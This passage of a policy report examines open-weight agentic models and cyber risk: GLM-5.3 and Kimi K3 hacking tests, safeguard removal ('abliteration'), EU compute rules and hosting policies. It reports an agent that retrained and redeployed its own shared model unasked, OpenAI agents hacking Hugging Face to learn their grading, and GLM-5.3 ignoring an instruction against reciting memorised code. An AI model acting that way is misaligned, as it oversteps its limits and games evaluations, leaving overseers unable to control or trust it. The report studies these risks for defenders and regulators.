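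S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_safe is the score after safety training alone. Plaut found a persistence of 84%. If S_help were 1.0 and S_safe were 2.0, that would correspond to an S_both of 1.84.

Plaut points out that this doesn't contradict the other results, because the kind of safety is different. The training also had two safeguards that ordinary SFT on successful trajectories lacks. First, Plaut used direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of attempts, one better than the other, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from its previous version. In the second stage, that previous version was the safety-trained model, so the penalty helped preserve the first stage's effect. Second, the helpfulness scores in the training data were almost unrelated to the safety scores, so the preferred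 attempts were not systematically the careless ones.

Across all of Plaut's training combinations, the more helpful models were generally less safe, even though the data contained attempts that scored well on both helpfulness and safety.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In Plaut's tests, acting too soon led only to a bad tool call in a simulation. An agent with access to its own weights can make longer-lasting changes. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a system that ran two copies of an open-weight model from the same weights file. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent maintained.

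The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented so that no model could know it. A request to subtract 1.09 from each rating and show the result in a new column should produce:

```
kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)
```

At first the application got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had the model's weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the new version. From then on, the application and every future copy of the agent ran on the new weights.

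Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Agents were less reliable at completing the update than at proposing it, according to Irregular's summary, which gives no rate.

Irregular then examined what else such an update could change. In one demonstration, the retrained model had learned sensitive information and could reproduce it without access to the source. In another, the model had lost a refusal it learned earlier. Both changes reached every service and agent that used the shared model, although a developer might expect a narrow repair to affect only kelp queries.

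The lost refusal would fit Hahm and colleagues' explanation if the agent's training examples all showed requests being answered, though Irregular's result doesn't establish the cause. The leaked information is easier to understand, because an agent that needs training examples may take them from any records it can read. In the shop from the first section, those might be customer messages with names and addresses. Access controls on the database would not apply to a copy in the model's weights, and deleting the original record would not delete that copy.

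The experiment shows that an ordinary request can lead to retraining, but not how often this happens in real companies. Irregular supplied everything the agent needed, and the model's score of zero on the language made retraining unusually attractive. Nobody had told the agent to leave the model alone, so it broke no explicit rule. Withholding training software would make the behavior less likely but might not prevent it, since *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that language models can edit their own weights.

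An agent that maintains a customer's application cannot overwrite a closed model's weights, but a company that hosts an open-weight model has to set that limit itself. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify the model, and requiring a separate evaluation and approval before deploying a new version. Hahm and colleagues' results suggest that this evaluation should include harmful requests, because a test on kelp queries alone would have shown only an improvement.

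## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: open-weight models released as agents

In most of the cases so far, someone downloaded a mediocre agent and trained it into a better one. By mid-2026, the developers of the largest open-weight models were doing this training themselves before release. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can carry out long tasks as soon as someone connects them to a harness. Their abilities at release therefore matter more than how much skill an attacker could add, which is what OpenAI had tried to find out with gpt-oss. Most of the public evidence on those abilities concerns hacking, which governments chose to test.

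### Size, hardware and training

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a figure of 320 billion parameters, which is probably the size of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, the starting model for Ultramarine 1 Flash. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), almost four times as many as GLM-5.3.

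Although both are mixture-of-experts models, all their parameters have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 753 gigabytes, so it needs ten 80-gigabyte processors, plus room for the text it is processing. Kimi K3 needs at least 35 of these processors. At the $2 per processor-hour that SERA's developers assumed, renting them would cost about $20 an hour for GLM-5.3 and $70 for Kimi K3. Neither model will run on a laptop, but a small company or a small criminal group could afford to rent the hardware.

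Z.ai used RL to train GLM-5.3 in simulated developer workstations. Specialised agents built the environments and wrote the programming tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also let the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. Moonshot also used RL to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to Maier, it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its further training, which included much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task.

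GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2, and both use the same base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai attributes every gain to the additional training, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. One of the largest gains was on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent has to turn each known vulnerability into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take over part of the machine. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

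That is Z.ai's own figure, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The gain in ordinary programming looks smaller. FrontierSWE, an outside ranking, places GLM-5.3 second and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

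### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches each open model with the closed model it most resembles and counts the months between their release dates. The comparison uses 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does, and several simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack.

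| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI gives the overall lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower estimate leaves out the last row of the table, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time. The estimate therefore describes the best open model at each kind of task, which is the right choice if the concern is what an attacker could download.

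The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It found that the model matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at hacking and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability, which put it about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

The lag may not keep shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their two estimates don't show that the lag has grown again.

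### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot had released its weights. Their main test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. The results below come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

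| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks in ten attempts | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 32% |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two | – |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

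The single complete attack came from only ten attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate would be useful to someone who attacks many networks and needs to get into only one. However, The Last Ones is easier than most real targets, because it was built with a route for the attacker, has no defenders, and does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

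AISI also can't tell why the open models get stuck. They may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or they may lose track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at step 11. If the models are losing track of the plan, ordinary agent training would also make them better attackers.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. When AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, it warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

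Much of that question had an answer less than five months after the announcement, with GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. They also used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

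Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Customers and regulators who worry about open-weight models may prefer Anthropic's models. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading US labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

Other testers support the finding about GLM-5.3's skill, though. CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking in its own assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote. Irregular, the company behind the kelp experiment, tested it on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The comparison of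 safeguards depends more on trusting Anthropic, because Anthropic chose the techniques and may already have trained Claude to resist them.

Irregular's results also show that some hacking benchmarks overstate a model's skill. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, but the model had often been trained on the original code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory, which gave it a clue or confirmed what it had already found. Recalling code this way would not help against a company's private software.

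### Whether anyone controls such an agent

AISI makes the clearest case for concern. A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the model is a capable agent, or someone can cheaply turn it into one, an attacker can have a skilled assistant that nobody else can observe or stop.

The argument's strongest claim is that nobody can take the model back. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people would modify or use GLM-5.3. It delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but the delay gave it no control over the model after release.

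Monitoring depends on where the model runs. Many users will pay a hosting company instead of renting ten processors, and the company can see their requests. So far, that visibility seems to offer little protection. In October, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai itself, to attack the Firefox browser in a test environment. They told the model it was a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no company stopped them (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). An attacker who wants to be certain of privacy can rent the processors directly.

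Users hardly need to remove these models' safeguards to use them for hacking. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in tests by AISI and CAISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks but complied when asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone who runs the model privately can get around its safeguards.

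A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning to hack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data in the model's training before releasing the weights. Whether this works depends partly on where the skill comes from. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 had "Emergent Cyber Capabilities" in its title, which suggests that the capabilities grew out of general training in programming, although Z.ai had also trained the model on hacking tasks. If most of the skill comes from general training, a developer can't remove it without making the model a worse programmer. Ament and colleagues took early benchmark results as a sign that K3.1 Pro might still be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of attack they had tested.

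There is weaker evidence that outsiders can cheaply add what models of this size lack. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score without a new base model, but it is a large developer, and several security companies helped it test the result. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of GLM-5.3 would need about 150 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though LoRA would need far fewer. The experiments with $36 of computing and with 78 trajectories suggest that a little training can improve a model a lot when it already has the skill, but none of those experiments involved training a model as large as GLM-5.3 to hack.

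The developer's control over a model is also different from the control held by the person running the agent. AISI's tests all began with an instruction to attack, so they show what a malicious user could do with the model but don't show that it would attack unprompted. Irregular found a problem that affects honest users too. In a separate test, it explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. A company that runs such an agent on its own systems can't assume it will follow a restriction, and Irregular advises testing this before giving the agent wider access.

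Closed models have this problem too. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes this and similar cases. OpenAI's control of the weights did not prevent the attack, but it meant that OpenAI had records to examine and could shut the agents down, which would be much harder with copies of a model on strangers' computers.

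### Lambert's reply and the attacks since

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to these warnings in early October in "The cyber risk discourse is broken". More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed, and no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had become available for download in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have accelerated existing trends rather than marked a sudden break. He also pointed out that people who predicted unprecedented harm from open-weight models had made a claim that events could now prove wrong.

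Within weeks, so many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software had become known that people began to speak of "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted to feeling nervous about it. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and hurried repairs.

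News of attacks continued in November. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies, but do not attribute any of them to GLM-5.3. Their list also includes events that were not attacks, such as a failed router upgrade that halted US flights. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, criticises commentators for conflating such events. One of Lawson's examples is a report of AI agents accessing bank accounts, though an agent that logs into an account may be working for the account's owner.

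In August, before GLM-5.3 was released, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This is the closest thing to an attribution, but "open-source agents" may refer to the harness, the model or both.

As far as public reports show, Lambert's observation was therefore still accurate in early December. But the lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic could document criminals and spies using Claude because their requests passed through its servers. If attackers run GLM-5.3 on rented processors, no developer has a record to publish. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes this lack of visibility central to the case for alarm and imagines criminals supervising teams of privately run hacking agents. If Saxe is right, few attacks would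 be traced to a model, however many there were.

Total damage is a better test than attribution, because victims notice their losses whatever software caused them. By that measure, the autumn of 2026 was bad, but essential services did not collapse, as some had feared they would. This fits Lambert's acceleration better than a sudden break. But three months is a short time, and the losses could also reflect the use of closed models or no AI at all.

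### The benefit to defenders

The same skills help people who protect software. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 and its testers found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. After it was attacked, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests. *When guardrails go wrong* cites this as a clear example of open models making defence easier. Investigators have to handle real attack code, so their requests are hard to distinguish from an attacker's.

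Open-weight models are also cheaper for both defenders and attackers, and defenders can use them without sending private code to another company. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. For short tasks that both models always solved, the average cost was $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6.

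Who gains more depends partly on how quickly a repair reaches users, as the Firefox experiment shows. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before it ships the updated browser, so in the meantime anyone can study the fix to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, using about $1,000 of computing. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

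The price does not include the more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues spent overall on the Firefox experiments, much of it on building and testing the setup. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about as much and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished vulnerability that GLM-5.3 had found. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

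Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Lawfare argues more broadly that governments should put their effort into better defences, because they can't keep dangerous models away from criminals. That argument is persuasive for models people have already downloaded, but less so for future ones, since a delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws first. AISI values the lag of open models for this reason.

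In early December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no attack route deliberately built in (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). If open models remain four to seven months behind the best closed ones, one will be able to do the same between about April and July 2027.

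## What licences, hosting platforms and EU law control after release

A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but some control remains. A licence sets conditions for using the weights, a hosting platform can refuse to distribute a file, and EU law places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models and on some of the people who modify them. These controls do little to restrict an ordinary agent fine-tune such as SERA, or copies of GLM-5.3 that someone has modified to stop refusing requests.

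### The one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, whoever puts a general-purpose model on the market is its provider. Providers must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the start of these powers as the end of the grace period.

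The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a test based on computing. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if

C_modification > C_original / 3

where each C is a number of training operations. A modifier who neither knows C_original nor can estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses a systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose.

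The guidelines appear not to have changed since July 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The calculation for SERA

For some large language models that use all their parameters for every token, as Qwen3-32B does, the guidelines accept the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Shen and colleagues trained their best model on 25,224 trajectories of at most 32,768 tokens each, in three passes. Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, so

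D ≤ 25,224 × 32,768 × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹

C ≤ 6 × (32.8 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁰

Alibaba reportedly trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that, 2.4 × 10²⁴, is about 4,800 times what SERA used.

This leaves out the work of the teacher model that produced the trajectories. For a starting model below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to parameter updates. Above that level, they also count the generation of synthetic data, including discarded data, unless the data is public. They never count the computing used to train the teacher, so a student can acquire skills that cost someone else millions of dollars to develop, with almost none of that cost reflected in the calculation.

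Including the teacher's work on the trajectories would not bring SERA near the limit. The $2,000 version used 960 GPU-hours for generation and training together. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of processors, the time, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The table applies it to that version and to DeepSWE's reinforcement learning, with the speed of 989 trillion operations per second and the 50% utilization from the Commission's own example:

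| Training applied to Qwen3-32B | Operations | Times below the actual limit | Times below the fallback limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SERA model, training only | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 4,800 | 68 |
| $2,000 SERA budget, with data generation | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1,400 | 20 |
| DeepSWE | 1.6 × 10²² | 140 | 2 |

DeepSWE's figure is probably too high, because RL rarely keeps processors that busy. The fallback limit is about 70 times stricter than the actual limit for Qwen3-32B, so a developer who can't find out how the model was trained could become a provider after much less fine-tuning. But developers of open-weight models often publish the two numbers the formula needs.

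Under the same assumptions, reaching the actual limit would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours, or $2.7 million at $2 an hour. DeepSWE used less than 1% of that. The European Commission intends that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider, according to its *General FAQ*, and those who do cross the limit have to document only their modification. For SERA, even this documentation would have been a small burden, since Ai2 had already published its data, code and method.

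The limit matters more when the starting model poses a systemic risk, because a modifier who crosses it takes on all the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This implies that the original provider should account for smaller modifications in its risk assessment, which can become outdated in the same way as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

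Someone who fine-tunes a model for their own attacks and never supplies it to others has not put it on the market, so the provider rules don't apply to them. Criminal law does apply, but enforcing it depends on the police finding them.

The Act also regulates AI systems according to their use, regardless of how much computing went into them. A company that turned a general agent into a tool for a high-risk area could take on new duties even if it did no further training of the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that this approach is difficult to apply to agents because their intended purpose can be hard to determine.

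### Whether a test of capability would do better

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on LIMI's 78 trajectories made a strong model much better at one agent benchmark, and removing a model's refusals can take almost no compute. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and allows other criteria.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing the behavior of the original and the modified model. They wrote the study for the Commission's research service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. Their preferred method scores both models on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

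d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's level on ability i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's level. If d exceeds a set threshold, the altered model counts as new.

Suppose one fine-tune raises a single ability from 3 to 4 and leaves the other three unchanged, so d is 1, while another raises all four by half a point, so d is 2. The second counts as the larger change, even if the first made the model much better at breaking into networks. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. SERA would probably go undetected by this measure too, since it improved far more on software issues than on unrelated tasks.

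Their alternative compares the two models' answers question by question. With questions about hacking, it could detect a narrow change that the broad profile misses. But it measures only how much the answers differ, so a model that had become safer could score as high as one that had become more dangerous.

Both methods would also largely miss a change in what a model is willing to do, because a model that has lost its refusals may have the same abilities as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such tendencies to the profile in future work. They also treat tools and harnesses as outside the model, although switching harnesses changed Devstral-2's score by more than SERA's training changed Qwen3-32B's.

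They describe testing for behavioral change as moderately burdensome, but it could be more burdensome for a small team. AISI estimated that one GLM-5.2 attempt at its simulated network cost $46. At that price, ten attempts each with the original and the modified model would cost $920, nearly half of SERA's $2,000 budget, and would cover only hacking. Biology tests need questions from experts, which few small developers could write or obtain.

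A regulator could take on most of this burden by studying common fine-tuning methods once and estimating how much change to expect from a given amount of data or compute. Developers would then only have to report those amounts. Making these estimates would be hard, because in LIMI's results the same trajectories helped some models far more than others. Useful estimates would have to account for the starting model, and perhaps the teacher model.

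A narrower rule looks more promising. Regulators could require tests of refusals and dangerous skills only for published modifications of models that are already highly capable, however little computing the modification took. This rule would exempt SERA but cover a version of GLM-5.3 trained for hacking. Small developers who work with the strongest models would still need help paying for the tests.

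### What the licences require

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a short licence common for ordinary software. Anyone may use, change, share or sell the model if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The licence doesn't ban hacking, so a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to break into a company breaks the law but not the licence. It also allows people to remove the model's refusals and publish the result, which is legal in most cases.

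Moonshot released Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of Kimi K3, under the MIT licence with one extra condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". This condition protects Moonshot's commercial interests and does not affect safety. Moonshot may have changed the terms for Kimi K3.

Only the copyright holder, or someone acting for it, can normally enforce such a licence. The victims of an attack can't, because they are not parties to it. Moonshot would have a reasonable chance of enforcing its licence against a large company, which has a visible product and assets to lose. To act against an anonymous attacker, it would first have to notice the breach, identify the person and find a court with authority over them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training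 program, rather than a person, sets the numbers.

In the EU, the licence also affects the developer's own duties. The provider of a free and open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment.

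A licence loses the exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The European Commission does allow a licence to require credit to the author. Kimi K2's extra condition falls somewhere between these last two cases, because it requires only a credit, and only above a certain size.

The question may not matter for the largest models, because the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were each trained on 30 trillion tokens, they would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by using about 56 billion parameters per token, which is 2% of Kimi K3's parameters and 7% of GLM-5.3's. Kimi K3 may well be above the threshold, but GLM-5.3's position is less clear. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities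 match those of the most advanced models.

The guidelines allow a licence to prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. Z.ai could therefore have banned attacks on computer systems without the Commission considering its licence any less open. Few criminals would have obeyed the ban, but it would have given Z.ai grounds to ask a hosting platform to remove copies altered for such attacks. Under the MIT licence, Z.ai has no such grounds if the uploader keeps the notice.

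### What Hugging Face removes

That leaves the decision to the platform. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model is the developer who uploads it to a repository, not the company that runs the repository. The content policy of Hugging Face, the largest such repository, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

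In July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. A common tag is "abliterated", after a technique that builds on 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internal computation could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models refuse much less often.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claims this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. An "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same account also stayed up.

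The name alone does not explain why Hugging Face removed one model and left the others. Stokel-Walker found models from other uploaders that were openly marketed for attacks, including versions of DeepSeek's models. One GLM-5.3 derivative is described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators claim to have tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about its decision.

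Publishers of these models and of the tools for making them argue that removing refusals doesn't give a model a harmful purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one such tool, Heretic, regards the safeguards as censorship and says removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". They have a point, because refusals also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated a break-in to its own systems. The argument is much weaker for a model advertised for attacks in its own description, which is the case the content policy seems to cover.

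Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. The size of that difference depends on the model and the task. GLM-5.3 as released refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks, so an abliterated copy adds little for those tasks. It adds more where the original refuses, as gpt-oss did when OpenAI asked it for long answers about biological threats. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the question.

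Even a clearer policy would be hard to apply across millions of models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site in November and found five with malicious content, including a Windows program hidden in the model files that gives an attacker remote access to the computer. Two of the five were advertised as "uncensored". A scanner can look for a hidden program because it doesn't belong in a model file. But the weights of an agent trained to attack networks look like any others, so a platform has to run the model or rely on its description, and an uploader can choose an innocuous name.

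People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models. An agent fine-tune removed from one site can likewise remain on other sites and on the computers of people who downloaded it.
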